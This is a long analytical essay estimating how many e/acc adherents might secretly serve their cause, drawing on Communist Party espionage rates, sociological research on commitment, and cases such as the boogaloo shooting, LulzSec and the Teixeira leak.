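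Far fewer people wrote anything of substance. Three pseudonymous writers produced the founding texts, and the same names recur in later debates. *What is up with e/acc*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many users worry about advanced AI, asks "Are there even many e/accs?" and finds very few notable ones. Its writer had been advising on whom a planned documentary should interview, and had recently watched another, *The AI Doc*, in which Beff Jezos had perhaps the most screen time of the optimists. Film-makers who want someone to speak against AI safety will often end up with Jezos. His appearances show that he is willing to talk, and they can make a small group seem to represent half of the public debate.

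Even fewer people may hold the strangest part of the doctrine, that AI should succeed humanity. In the comments on *What is up with e/acc*, one reader thought many adherents were openly interested in AI as humanity's successor. Another replied that people who want this were "a relatively small, fairly wacky group", and that if e/acc ever mattered it would not be because of them. Neither commenter had counted adherents, but their disagreement affects the estimate because someone who merely expects AI to cure diseases and someone who would welcome humanity's replacement may both call themselves e/acc.

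### People with access

The people relevant to covert service are those with access to model weights, chip designs, security systems or confidential government decisions. No available figures show how many of them are adherents. A survey of AI workers would help only if it asked about e/acc by name and how strongly people felt, because wanting faster progress is an ordinary opinion in a technology company. An engineer may want faster AI to finish a project or earn a bonus, without any interest in e/acc's ideas about the will of the universe.

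Some evidence suggests that few adherents have access to the systems at leading AI laboratories. The New Atlantis observed that e/acc had become popular with many technologists who did not work on AI. It had caught the attention of co-founders of Notion, which makes note-taking software, and Intercom, which makes customer-service software. Bashir told Cortés that people who felt closely aligned with the movement tied their identities to being "builders" or founders. The founder of a small company may know nothing about the systems at a leading laboratory.

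The movement also looked down on some of the jobs that offer the most access. According to an essay in The New Atlantis, the people in the industry who would best represent "decels" were employees of the largest technology companies, whom the essay portrayed as tamed and corporate. People who enjoy this mockery may be less likely to work at such companies, or at least to say they do. But an engineer at a large company may find the mockery of cautious managers very appealing.

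In September 2026 Xataka, a Spanish technology site, described rationalists, effective altruists and accelerationists as few in number but present where decisions are made. Much of its evidence concerns the camps that fear AI, though. For example, people worried about the risks founded the AI company Anthropic, and OpenAI directors with links to effective altruism voted to dismiss Altman. Its main evidence for accelerationists is that their ideas reached the White House. But an official who favours faster AI development need not be an adherent of e/acc, and the number of such officials is a poor guide to how many engineers share their views.

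### Growth and decline through 2026

The evidence of growth comes from 2022 and 2023, when e/acc went from a few people talking at night to parties and magazine profiles. The signs since then are mixed. *The slow death of the accelerationist* (2026), another post on LessWrong, calls the movement "for the most part, dead" and says it gets little or no mention on Twitter or popular technology podcasts. According to the post, the movement had been a coalition, united mainly by rebellion, of founders of small software companies, famous venture capitalists, and "far right exhibitionists" who enjoyed the attention and money they got from Twitter.

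Many LessWrong users oppose e/acc and may be pleased to declare it dead. The claim about podcasts is also too strong, since a16z posted its debate between Verdon and Buterin in April 2026. But opponents often watch a movement closely, so they may be right that the label is fading. Online fashions usually fade, and e/acc began as a joke about effective altruism, which would lose its point once everyone had heard it.

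According to Xataka, accelerationism has become official national policy under President Trump, which fits with a decline in use of the "e/acc" label. If so, people who wanted faster AI had less need for a rebellious name, and some may have stopped using it without changing their views. The number of self-described adherents could therefore fall in the same year that more people come to agree with them.

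It is hard to know how a shrinking audience affects the number of sincere adherents. Those who joined for attention would presumably leave first, so sincere people could make up a larger share of those remaining even as the total fell. The audience might halve and lose hardly any of the people who would take a risk. The counts of 50,000 and 67,100 are nearly three years old, so they probably overstate the active audience in 2026.

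### A ceiling from the Communist Party

The American Communist Party in the 1940s allows a rough calculation of how many covert servants a movement of a given size might produce. It had a known membership, and the Venona project gives a partial count of its spies. Venona was a secret American programme, begun in 1943, that decrypted some of the cables between Moscow and Soviet intelligence officers in the United States. Historians who have worked through the decrypts count about 350 Americans and US residents in covert contact with Soviet intelligence. Party membership stood at around 75,000 in the middle of the decade, though it rose and fell. Dividing the two gives a rate:

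350 / 75,000 ≈ 0.47 percent, or about one member in 214

At the same rate, 50,000 adherents would produce about 230 people in covert contact with some outside power or group. But few followers of a Twitter account are committed to anything it says. If one follower in ten were sincere, the 5,000 sincere adherents would produce about 23 such people. The Venona cases built up over several years, so these would too.

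This rate already accounts for access, because its denominator includes all 75,000 communists, most of whom were factory workers, students, teachers and clerks with no secrets to give. If, for illustration, 5 percent of members, or 3,750 people, held positions that interested Soviet intelligence, the 350 would be about 9 percent of those with access. If 5 percent of the 5,000 sincere adherents also had access, that would be 250 people, and 9 percent of them is again about 23. Multiplying the 23 by 5 percent because few adherents have access would discount for access twice and give roughly one person.

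The rate would need adjusting if access were more common in e/acc than it was in the party. If 20 percent of sincere adherents had useful positions, four times the share assumed for communists, the estimate would rise from 23 to about 93. This is a real possibility because e/acc grew up around the technology industry. But e/acc is also popular with ordinary users and with founders outside AI, which makes such a high share less likely, and nobody has measured the share for either movement.

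The counts of contacts and party members are also uncertain. The codebreakers read only part of the traffic, so Venona must have missed some contacts. If it missed as many as it found, the true total was 700. Turnover in the party has the opposite effect on the estimate. If three people passed through the party for every one on the rolls at a given moment, then the 350 contacts came from 225,000 members and former members. The table shows how the estimate changes with these assumptions and with the number of sincere adherents.

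| Sincere adherents | 350 contacts among 225,000 people (0.16%) | 350 among 75,000 (0.47%) | 700 among 75,000 (0.93%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 23 | 47 |
| 50,000 | 78 | 233 | 467 |

Uncertainty about the number of sincere adherents affects the estimate more than uncertainty about the historical rates, because the group sizes vary by a factor of a hundred and the rates by a factor of six. The follower counts give no reason to assume that one in ten followers is sincere rather than one in a hundred. If the true number were closer to the few hundred people who came to the San Francisco party, the middle column would give about two cases.

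Even the middle column is better treated as a ceiling than as a forecast, for several reasons. Communists had given far more to their party than anyone is expected to give to e/acc. Soviet intelligence officers were already in the country looking for sympathisers, with help from some party officials, and no comparable effort to recruit e/acc adherents is known. For part of the period the Soviet Union was also a wartime ally, so passing it a secret could seem less like betrayal. Covert contact is also a looser test than covert service, since a person could meet an intelligence officer and hand over very little.

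This is only a loose ceiling, because it would be too low if adherents had much more access than communists did, or if Venona missed most of its targets. The rate for people with security clearances gives a much lower figure. Even at one case in 100,000, the upper limit of Taylor and Snow's estimate, a thousand adherents with access would produce only 0.01 cases, against 93 if they behaved like the communists in the illustration. Follower counts cannot narrow this gap, a factor of more than 9,000. Which estimate is closer depends on whether membership of e/acc changes people as much as membership of the Communist Party did.

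## What it costs to belong

Members of the American Communist Party paid dues, sold the party's newspaper on the street and could lose their jobs if an employer found out they belonged. Sacrifices like these, known as costly commitment, keep out the half-hearted and bind those who stay. Effective accelerationism asks almost nothing of its members. Research on communes, churches and civil rights volunteers gives some idea of how much such sacrifices matter, though none of it concerns spies.

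### Communes that lasted and communes that failed

In the 1960s the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied why a few nineteenth-century American utopian communities lasted for generations while most broke up within years. In *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968) she compared nine that lasted with 21 that did not. To count as successful, a community had to survive for at least 25 years, according to the Foundation for Intentional Community's *The Value of Community* (2017). She searched each community's historical record for practices that might tie members to the group.

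Kanter thought people stay in a group because leaving would cost them too much, because they are attached to the other members, or because they accept its rules as right. She found two processes behind each of these motives. Talking About Organizations' *Commitment and Community*, a podcast episode on her 1972 book, lists all six:

- **Sacrifice.** Members give up something they enjoy. The Shakers gave up sex, and several communes banned alcohol or tobacco.
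- **Investment.** Members put in property or labour that they cannot take back. In 1818 the Harmony Society, a German religious commune, burned the book that recorded what each family had contributed.
- **Renunciation.** Members loosen ties that compete with the group. At Oneida, in New York, every man counted as married to every woman, so that couples would not put each other first.
- **Communion.** Members work, eat and worship together until they think of themselves as one body.
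- **Mortification.** Members give up a private self and let the group reshape them. At Oneida, people sat in silence while others listed their faults.
- **Transcendence.** Members feel part of something greater than themselves, to which they owe obedience. Kanter's 1968 article called this "surrender".

The communities that lasted generally used more of these practices than those that failed. But only nine lasted, all of them religious, so Kanter could not fully separate the effect of the practices from that of faith. A commune that lasts for decades also has more time to develop customs and leave records of them. Kirkus Reviews called her book, *Commitment and Community*, thoughtful but "somewhat rosy".

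Kanter was also explaining why people stay in a group, whereas covert service requires them to break the law for one. Her work is relevant mainly because covert service can last decades, as it did for Walter and Gwendolyn Myers, and someone who drifts out of a movement after two years is unlikely to keep lying for it that long.

### Why useless rules can help a group

The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994) that churches that make life difficult for their members often do better than lenient ones, partly because strictness deters free-riders. A congregation depends on its members to make it warm, helpful and well run, and a half-hearted member can enjoy the result while contributing little. The church cannot easily measure anyone's sincerity, but it can require a visible sacrifice, such as wearing unusual clothes or giving up dancing, that only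 sincere people will accept.

Suppose half the members of a church are committed and put in ten hours a week, while the other half are lukewarm and put in two, for an average of six. Each hour of average effort is worth ten points to a committed member and three to a lukewarm one, so the committed get 60 points each and the lukewarm 18. The church then adopts a dress rule so embarrassing that it takes 35 points from everyone. The lukewarm leave, because they could get at most 30 points even from a church full of committed people. Average effort rises to ten hours, and each committed member now gets 100 points minus 35, or 65, which is more than before even though the rule itself produces nothing useful.

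A rule that took away 50 points would leave committed members worse off too, and Iannaccone accepted that a church can be too strict. In his survey data, members of strict denominations had lower incomes on average than members of mainstream ones, but they gave more money, attended services more often and joined fewer outside groups.

Kanter thought that costs change people, because they become more attached to a cause after giving up a lot for it. In Iannaccone's account, costs can work just by sorting people who already differ. If he is right, a movement without costs may contain people as committed as any Communist, but nobody can tell who they are. This would make it harder for them to act together, because someone planning a secret breach has to know whom to trust, and an adherent who has only posted jokes has given no evidence of what he would do under questioning.

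### When sacrifice does not bind

In a study published in 2000, the anthropologist Richard Sosis tested these ideas on a larger scale by comparing 200 nineteenth-century American communes, 88 religious and 112 secular. Twenty years after founding, 39 percent of the religious communes still existed, against 6 percent of the secular ones.

In 2003 Sosis and Eric Bressler examined whether the demands communes made on their members explained how long the communes lasted. They counted the burdensome requirements in 83 communes, such as restrictions on food, dress, property and contact with outsiders. Religious communes imposed more than twice as many as secular ones. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, but the number made no difference among secular communes. Sosis argued that believers treat a sacred rule as beyond question, while members of a secular group keep asking whether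 a rule is worth the trouble.

If this is right, e/acc could not strengthen its adherents' commitment simply by demanding more of them. It would first have to make its goal sacred, because engineers and founders who admire efficiency would quickly question pointless rules.

The effect of religion on commune survival may not be general, however. Bader, Mencken and Parker, in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, followed 454 modern American communes from 1995 onwards. After they controlled for other factors, religion had no significant direct effect on survival, which depended on a commune's population, its age and whether it owned its land. Earlier researchers had mostly compared religious and secular communes without such controls, so some of the apparent effect of faith may have been due to size or property. Because the 454-commune study measured faith rather than strictness, it casts more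 doubt on the contrast between religious and secular groups than on the idea that costs bind people.

### Friends who go too

Doug McAdam's research bears most closely on who will take a serious risk. In the summer of 1964, civil rights organisations brought hundreds of volunteers, most of them white students from the North, to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in "freedom schools". Organisers told them to bring $500 for bail. In the first days of the project, members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers.

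McAdam, a sociologist, found the volunteers' original application forms and compared 720 applicants who went to Mississippi with 241 who withdrew. The forms asked about their reasons for applying, the organisations they belonged to and their past activism. They also asked for the names of at least ten people to keep informed, so McAdam could see who knew whom before anyone left home.

One in four of these 961 applicants withdrew, though all had volunteered in writing. Those who went had belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work and had more and closer ties to other volunteers. McAdam concluded in his book *Freedom Summer*, in a passage reproduced in *Activism and social linkages*, that the volunteers were "not appreciably more committed" than those who stayed at home, but that their ties to the project put them in a better position to act. His comparison covers only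 people who had already applied, so it does not show that uncommitted people will take risks because their friends do.

In 1993 McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen reanalysed the same data and qualified the finding. After they controlled for other factors, having a close friend in the project did not by itself predict who went. The best predictor was a strong identity, such as Christian or teacher, that an applicant's friends or organisations supported and linked to the project. For e/acc, this would mean that an adherent's friends would have to see a secret breach as something a real accelerationist does. At present they see posting, building and investing that way.

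Freedom Summer was public, and newspapers and families followed what happened to the volunteers. A covert agent can confide in very few people, so the ties that matter for recruitment are to people already involved. Soviet espionage in America often spread through such ties. Julius Rosenberg, for example, recruited several college classmates and his wife's brother. No adherent of e/acc is known to have taken a comparable risk for the movement, so others have no known example among their friends to follow.

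### E/acc against Kanter's six mechanisms

Of Kanter's six mechanisms, e/acc has weak versions of three and lacks the other three.

Effective accelerationism requires no **sacrifice**. It has no fasts, vows or forbidden pleasures, and it celebrates growth and abundance. Many adherents work long hours, but they would probably do so anyway because their companies reward it.

**Investment** is also absent from the movement itself. Someone who loses interest can delete the label and keep everything they own. Some supporters have put years and a great deal of money into AI companies, but that ties them to the companies rather than to the movement.

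The movement demands little **renunciation**. Adherents who mock "decels" can lose friends who worry about AI, particularly in San Francisco, where the two camps often work at the same companies and go to the same parties. But nobody has to break with family, change jobs or stop talking to opponents. Guillaume Verdon himself debated Vitalik Buterin, one of the movement's friendlier critics, in 2026.

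There is more evidence of **communion**. The founders became friends in late-night audio rooms, and sympathisers could meet at the San Francisco party in 2023. Kanter thought that persecution could also unite a group, and adherents enjoy describing themselves as a minority that the press and regulators despise. But they do not live or work together as a movement, and many know each other only by pseudonym. A few may be close friends, and a small circle like that would matter more for covert service than the strength of the movement as a whole.

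**Mortification** is absent from e/acc, and pseudonyms make it harder. Members of Oneida exposed their private selves to the group, whereas an e/acc poster can invent a bolder persona, show the group only that persona, and abandon it without explanation.

**Transcendence** is the strongest of the six. The "will of the universe" is larger than any person, and the Adevărul essay describes accelerationism as a new religion in which progress has become almost a moral obligation. It calls the movement's vision nearly metaphysical and mentions that people associate Beff Jezos with the phrase "thermodynamic priest". But the essay is critical of the movement, and "religion" is a common insult for an ideology. Kanter also had in mind a feeling of awe that leads to obedience, but e/acc's founders distrust central authority and the movement gives its followers no one to obey.

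The Communist Party would have scored much higher. It practiced "criticism and self-criticism" and expelled dissenters, whose old comrades often stopped speaking to them. This is one more reason to treat the estimate based on the party's record as an upper limit.

Kanter designed her list for people who lived together, so any loose online movement would score badly on it. Some hackers who went to prison belonged to groups that would have scored no better. A low score is therefore good evidence that e/acc does not bind most of its followers, but weaker evidence that none of them would take a risk.

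### What exposure cost Verdon

Before Forbes named Verdon on 1 December 2023, its reporters had matched details of the Beff Jezos account to his career, and a forensic expert had compared recordings of Verdon's and Jezos's voices. Verdon then confirmed that he ran the account. He had kept this secret for about a year and a half and did not choose to reveal it, so his case is a small test of how much exposure harms an adherent.

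The article seems to have done him little harm. Well-known investors defended him, and the account gained followers. Within days his start-up, Extropic, which designs computer chips, announced that it had raised $14.1 million. The company had almost certainly arranged the money before the article appeared, so the announcement shows that the investors did not withdraw, but not that the publicity helped. He still appears in public under both names.

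He lost his privacy, and he could no longer post outrageous things without people linking them to his company. He did not choose this loss, so it is not evidence of whether he would have accepted a greater one.

Exposure did him little damage because he was hiding nothing disgraceful or illegal, and the people whose opinion mattered to his career mostly liked the account. An engineer caught passing on an employer's secrets would lose their job and might go to prison, and the same investors would probably avoid them. The episode may mislead adherents if they conclude that being exposed helps a career.

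### Who has paid a price in the dispute over AI

No adherent of e/acc is publicly known to have been fired, sued, arrested or jailed for something done to advance the movement's aims. A dismissal covered by a confidentiality agreement might never reach the press, and a successful covert act would leave no public record. But hostile journalists and bloggers have watched the movement since 2023 and would probably have reported an arrest.

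People who want AI to slow down have given up more than effective accelerationists. In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as its systems became more powerful. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed refusing would cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After Vox reported on these agreements in May, OpenAI said it would not cancel former employees' vested shares.

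Members of Stop AI, a small protest group, accepted arrest by San Francisco police for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices in 2024 and 2025. In September 2025 a protester spent weeks on hunger strike outside Anthropic.

The most prominent recent case is Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic*, he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He left Anthropic after four months, and its employees must stay for six before their shares vest, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for Axios.

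Coxon's sacrifice was real but limited. He gave up shares in Anthropic, though Mills does not say how much they were worth, and he still has shares in OpenAI. Other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly those from Google, had worked at their companies for years and presumably kept their shares. The headline calls Coxon a whistleblower, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He was warning about what the pressure to race would lead to.

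Coxon was not alone. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Much like McAdam's volunteers, someone who can expect a senior colleague to agree in public is better placed to act on a belief.

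All of these people acted openly. Kokotajlo and Coxon resigned before criticising their employers, and the protesters wanted cameras present. Their actions show that some people in the movement for slower AI will make personal sacrifices for their beliefs, but they are not evidence that these people would act in secret.

The contrast is also weaker evidence about e/acc adherents' conviction than it first seems. Someone who works at an AI company and wants AI to slow down is likely to come into conflict with their employer and have to choose between belief and salary, while someone who wants it to speed up can usually keep both. Adherents may have given up nothing because they haven't had to. To find out how much they would give up, we would need cases where acceleration was bad for their careers, and so far there have been very few.

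### The lone believer

All of this research is about groups, but one person can do a great deal of harm without belonging to any. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", posted or planted bombs for 17 years because he wanted to bring down industrial society. He killed three people, injured 23 others and went to prison for life. He was totally convinced of a view of technology opposite to e/acc's, but he acted alone, so no measure of how much a movement asks of its members would have identified him.

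A more relevant case is Theodore Hall, who was 19 and working on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos in 1944 when, without being recruited, he offered its secrets to the Soviet Union. He later said he had feared an American monopoly on atomic weapons after the war. An adherent who thought one company or government was about to monopolise advanced AI could reason in much the same way without ever having attended a meeting or paid a subscription.

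But Hall was not quite alone. His former Harvard roommate, Saville Sax, went with him to look for a Soviet contact in New York and later worked as his courier. Hall also had a state to give the secrets to. A lone adherent of e/acc could act without a movement, but would probably still want at least one friend who approved, and would need somewhere to send whatever they took. They could publish it online without any contact, so a single leak is easier to imagine from a lone believer than years of secret work.

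If lone believers are the main danger, e/acc's low demands on its members do not protect against them. Such a person could use any e/acc slogan as a justification, but could also use many other doctrines, and someone that determined might have found one of those instead.

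## Whether a joking movement can hold real conviction

E/acc is easy to join, and its adherents joke about almost everything they believe. The movement has a parody name and a parody flag, and its founders call thermodynamics their god. Joking does not rule out being serious enough to risk prison. Members of LulzSec, a hacking group named after internet slang for laughter, went to prison, and two men who attacked federal guards had adopted "boogaloo," a pun on a film title, as their watchword. Whether e/acc could hold real conviction depends on what its jokes do for the people who tell them.

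A joke can do at least four things in a movement:

- It can be all there is. People repeat a slogan because it is funny and drop it when it stops being funny.
- It can hide a belief. The speaker means it, but can claim to be joking if an employer or the police object.
- It can bond insiders, who recognise each other by what they laugh at, whether or not they believe it.
- It can turn into belief. Someone repeats a line for fun, enjoys the company, and after a while means it.

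One post can do all four for different readers. Jokes that hide a belief or turn into one raise the most concern about covert service, because they leave a few sincere people in a crowd that looks frivolous.

### What the founders' jokes were for

People can make many e/acc jokes without believing in the movement. The small stars on the parody flag of June 2022 stood for technology, the market, alignment and "poasting", according to Know Your Meme. That December, Beff Jezos joked about the movement's "Christian faction" blessing computer chips before a training run. He also admitted that the launch was a bit of a "shitpost", and the movement's name makes fun of another movement. But the founders published their *Notes*, a footnoted essay on thermodynamics, only 40 days after the label appeared, which suggests they weren't only joking.

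Four weeks after Forbes named him as Beff Jezos, Guillaume Verdon claimed on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the jokes had been a cover. In the podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he says that e/acc grew "under the radar" because it was "camouflaged as sort of meta-ironic", meaning outsiders could not tell whether its adherents were serious. The founders would "sneak in deep truths" among the memes. He thought this worked because it is very hard to argue with a cartoon frog and take yourself seriously.

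Verdon's claim to have had a strategy is the best evidence that e/acc was never only a joke, but he gained by making it. Reporters had just contacted his investors about the account, and a founder would rather appear to have had a strategy than to have been messing about. He was also hiding very little. The founders had already published their views on physics, markets and posthumanism, so the humour protected those views from ridicule rather than hiding them from the police.

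Verdon wanted to "engineer a movement of viral optimism" and described packing messages so that social media algorithms would spread them. This doesn't show that he believes the messages, since an advertiser could do the same for a product he never uses. But Verdon does give a reason for wanting people to believe. He calls optimism "hyperstitious", meaning that believing in a better future makes it more likely. On this theory, a meme succeeds if it cheers someone up enough to start a company, which is very different from asking that person to break the law.

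The founders are milder when they are serious than when they are joking. The New Atlantis quotes Bayeslord as saying he did not want to see another tweet claiming e/acc opposed work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. He called "reliability engineering" valuable, though he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". Verdon told Fridman that anyone who deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does and that customers would demand outside audits. He also said he would support AI safety work if nobody else were doing it. He objected to a proposal that companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety, and called safety "the perfect cover" for centralising power.

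Verdon's account of his persona suggests that these calm statements are sincere, and not a disguise meant for listeners with money or influence. He says that he took his own thoughts and made them "a bit more extreme" for Beff Jezos. His conduct also matches the milder version, since he runs a chip company and debates his critics in public. But readers who see only the posts do not see the milder version. In March 2023 Grimes warned the founders that they were "freaking people out" and that powerful people were watching. One Twitter user claimed to have met an adherent who said the point of e/acc was to let the robots win and murder us. The user may have invented this as a joke, and the same possibility makes any of these posts hard to use as evidence of what adherents believe.

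E/acc's in-jokes do bond people. Verdon thinks many people feel they belong to no group. Asked whether e/acc was a cult, he said it was fun and rebellious, with "no ceremony and robes". Fridman said "Not yet", and Verdon agreed. This bond takes little commitment, because repeating a meme requires no sacrifice.

Verdon is the best example of a joke turning serious. He told Fridman that he first thought of Beff as just a character, but began to wonder about this when people who met him insisted that he was Beff. He says the two identities had started to merge in his mind before Forbes exposed him. Forbes had quoted a similar remark about his side business in NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, which began as an April Fools' joke and continued once it made real money. He called it "meta-ironic" at first and "post-ironic" later. He also took a real risk for a lawful business that he expected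 to succeed, leaving Google, selling his car, moving in with his parents and buying about $100,000 worth of computer chips.

### Research on irony

In 2009 Heather LaMarre and two colleagues asked 332 people about Stephen Colbert, a comedian who played a conservative television host. Conservatives and liberals found him equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to think that he was only pretending to joke and meant what he said about politics. People who laugh at the same post may therefore disagree, without noticing, about whether it is a joke.

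In an experiment published in 1954, Irving Janis and Bert King had students give short talks in favour of assigned opinions. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further towards the assigned opinion than students who only listened. A single talk changed opinions only slightly, and no one had to act on the result. Still, a person who argues in character every day for a year and a half might drift the same way, as Verdon says he did.

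Most research on joking in online movements concerns the far right and related movements, and the boogaloo movement is the case researchers have studied most closely to see how memes lead to violence. Its name comes from the 1984 film *Breakin' 2: Electric Boogaloo*. According to the ADL, an American organisation that monitors extremism, people had long used the title to mock any sequel, calling George W. Bush's presidency "Bush 2: Electric Boogaloo", for example. Some gun owners began to use another version, "Civil War 2: Electric Boogaloo", for a real conflict they expected over gun confiscation.

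Researchers at CTEC, a centre for the study of extremism at the Middlebury Institute, traced the meme through archives of the online forum 4chan. They found that it took hold almost simultaneously among gun enthusiasts and racists, because many people used both groups' boards. In 2018 and 2019 the discussion moved to Facebook, into groups with names such as "Big Igloo Bois". Researchers can use such archives to find where a phrase spread, but not to learn what the people who typed it wanted.

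The European Center for Populism Studies' *Boogaloo Bois* describes a 2020 study by Goldenberg and Finkelstein of more than 100 million social media comments. They concluded that the boogaloo meme was a joke for some people and a way for others to circulate instructions for an insurgency. They compared its effect to the hijackers of 11 September 2001 turning off their planes' transponders, because extremists could disappear among innocent messages. But if jokes hide extremists from readers, they also hide them from software that counts words, so the study is better evidence that jokes can hide violent people than of how many were hiding.

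The number of arrests can be roughly compared with the size of the boogaloo movement's online following. In June 2020 GNET (2020) counted 87 public Facebook pages and 13 private groups that promoted the movement, and the public pages had 486,000 likes. ISD (2022), a think tank that studies extremism, cites an ADL list of 15 instances of boogaloo-related arrests in 2019 and 2020. One of them involved 13 people, so the police arrested at least 27 people, or about one for every 18,000 likes. One fan can like many pages, and if the average fan liked ten, there was about one arrest for every 1,800 fans.

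At the higher rate, police would arrest about 28 people in an audience of 50,000, like that of Beff Jezos. That is almost certainly too many for e/acc, because boogaloo memes were about armed revolt and many fans already owned guns. The rate is more useful for showing that even when the jokes were about killing officials, the great majority of people who enjoyed them did nothing that led to an arrest.

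### From a film joke to murder

For many people the boogaloo was a long-running social media joke rather than a real wish for violence, according to ASPI, an Australian think tank. People did not agree on what should start the imagined civil war or what should follow it. This changed quickly in 2020, which ASPI attributes partly to events and partly to how social media platforms shape people's responses to them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Evolution of the Boogaloo Movement* finds memes about the boogaloo as early as 2012, a deliberate effort to spread them by autumn 2019, and a marked rise in offline activity, including violence, in 2020.

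Steven Carrillo, an Air Force staff sergeant in California, was part of that rise. According to KQED's *Ex-Air Force Sergeant With Extremist Ties Sentenced to 41 Years*, he asked on Facebook on 28 May 2020 whether anyone was "down to boog" and said he was ready to act. Robert Justus, whom he had met online, joined him. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Defendant in 2020 Drive-by-Shooting of Court Security Officers Sentenced to Life*, Carrillo wrote that it was a great opportunity to target the "soup bois", boogaloo slang for federal agents, and Justus replied "Let's boogie."

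The next evening, while crowds in Oakland protested against the police killing of George Floyd, Justus drove a van past the federal courthouse and Carrillo fired about 19 shots at two guards, killing Dave Patrick Underwood and badly wounding the other. Carrillo and Justus hoped to set off more violence against the government.

The slang gave the two men cover, because a stranger could have taken "Let's boogie" for nonsense. But they had also stated plainly what they wanted to do. Justus had posted in February that he had a "bloodlust for police", and two days before the attack he shared a picture of an officer being shot in the head.

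Neither man acted as if he had accepted the consequences. Carrillo stayed free for eight days, then killed a sheriff's deputy, Damon Gutzwiller, in an ambush before the police captured him. He pleaded guilty to the federal charges in 2022, after prosecutors agreed not to seek the death penalty, and received 41 years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Steven Carrillo Sentenced to 41 Years in Prison for Murder* reports that he admitted in his plea agreement that he had meant to kill both guards. He later pleaded guilty to killing Gutzwiller and received a life sentence, which Task & Purpose's *Former Air Force sergeant sentenced to life for killing a cop* reports he is serving concurrently. Justus destroyed evidence while he continued to post against the police. When he learned that he was under investigation, he went to a federal building and told the FBI about his part. He then went to trial,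 and the judge sentenced him to life.

This was political murder rather than covert service, so its relevance is narrow. Two people took an enormous risk for what they thought a joke meant, though they shared that joke with hundreds of thousands of others. But a joke about civil war, taken seriously, is a call to violence, while e/acc's jokes, taken seriously, are a call to build things.

### The hackers who did it for the "lulz"

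Anonymous, a loose confederation of hackers and their supporters, grew out of the same message board as the boogaloo meme. Its members did a great deal for "lulz", or laughs, but they also acted for causes. Between December 2010 and June 2011 they attacked the websites of Visa, MasterCard and PayPal because the companies would not process donations to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leading Member Of The International Cybercriminal Group “Lulzsec” Sentenced* describes these attacks and LulzSec, a smaller group that several hackers formed in May 2011. LulzSec broke into the systems of the broadcaster PBS in retaliation for a documentary it disliked, and took data on about 100,000 users from Sony Pictures.

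LulzSec's best-known member was Hector Monsegur, or "Sabu", whom other hackers saw as a "hacker demigod", according to WVTF's *Former LulzSec Hacker Turned Informant Avoids Further Jail Time* (2014). The FBI arrested him in June 2011, and he agreed to help almost at once. He went back online under his old name, and CBS News' *Hacker who helped feds faces no more prison time* reports that he worked around the clock with agents at his side. The government credits him with identifying eight of his co-conspirators and helping to prevent or limit more than 300 attacks, while Anonymous called him a "snitch". In May 2014 a judge sentenced him to the seven months he had already served.

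Jeremy Hammond, an anarchist from the Chicago suburbs, was one of the eight. In December 2011 he broke into Stratfor, a private intelligence firm in Texas, and passed millions of its emails to WikiLeaks. The hackers also took 60,000 credit card numbers and reportedly used them to give $700,000 to charities. By then Monsegur had been working for the FBI for about six months. Hammond pleaded guilty in May 2013 and was sentenced to ten years in prison.

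He was due for release in December 2019, according to Gizmodo. That autumn prosecutors in Virginia ordered him to testify before a grand jury, which many people believed was investigating WikiLeaks. He refused, and in October a judge found him in contempt, which could have kept him in custody for up to 18 more months. In ABC7 Chicago's *Suburban Chicago 'hacktivist' vows to stonewall grand jury after contempt order*, he promises "silence over freedom". He refused again in March 2020, the day before the court dismissed the grand jury, and left prison that November, eleven months later than expected. His supporters say the order to testify also interrupted a drug treatment programme that would have helped him get out sooner.

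Hammond meets the definition of covert service because he acted secretly and repeatedly, broke the law for a cause, and accepted the risk of prison. SC Magazine's *Stratfor hacker Hammond in contempt for refusing to answer grand jury questions* reports his statement that he had known he could go to prison and "fought on anyway". He hid the theft but published what he took, which puts him closer to a leaker than to a spy.

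Monsegur and Hammond shared jokes, targets and a chat room, so the group's style cannot explain why Monsegur informed on his friends and Hammond refused to talk. Their earlier lives were quite different. Monsegur started out in the early 2000s stealing credit card details to sell, and when he was arrested he was raising two young relatives. Hammond had already been arrested a dozen times and served a federal prison sentence for hacking. His convictions were older than LulzSec, and Anonymous mostly gave him colleagues and targets. If someone like Hammond ever joins e/acc, he too may arrive with his beliefs already formed, and the movement's jokes will be a poor guide to them.

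### Jack Teixeira and the wish to impress friends

Jack Teixeira did much of what a covert agent does, but without a cause. He joined the Massachusetts Air National Guard in 2019 and maintained classified computers at a base on Cape Cod. He received a top-secret clearance in 2021, at about 19. From January 2022 until April 2023 he copied out or photographed hundreds of pages of secret documents, many about the war in Ukraine, and posted them on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. GBH's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024) reports that he also shared racist and sexist memes in the chatroom with other gun and military enthusiasts.

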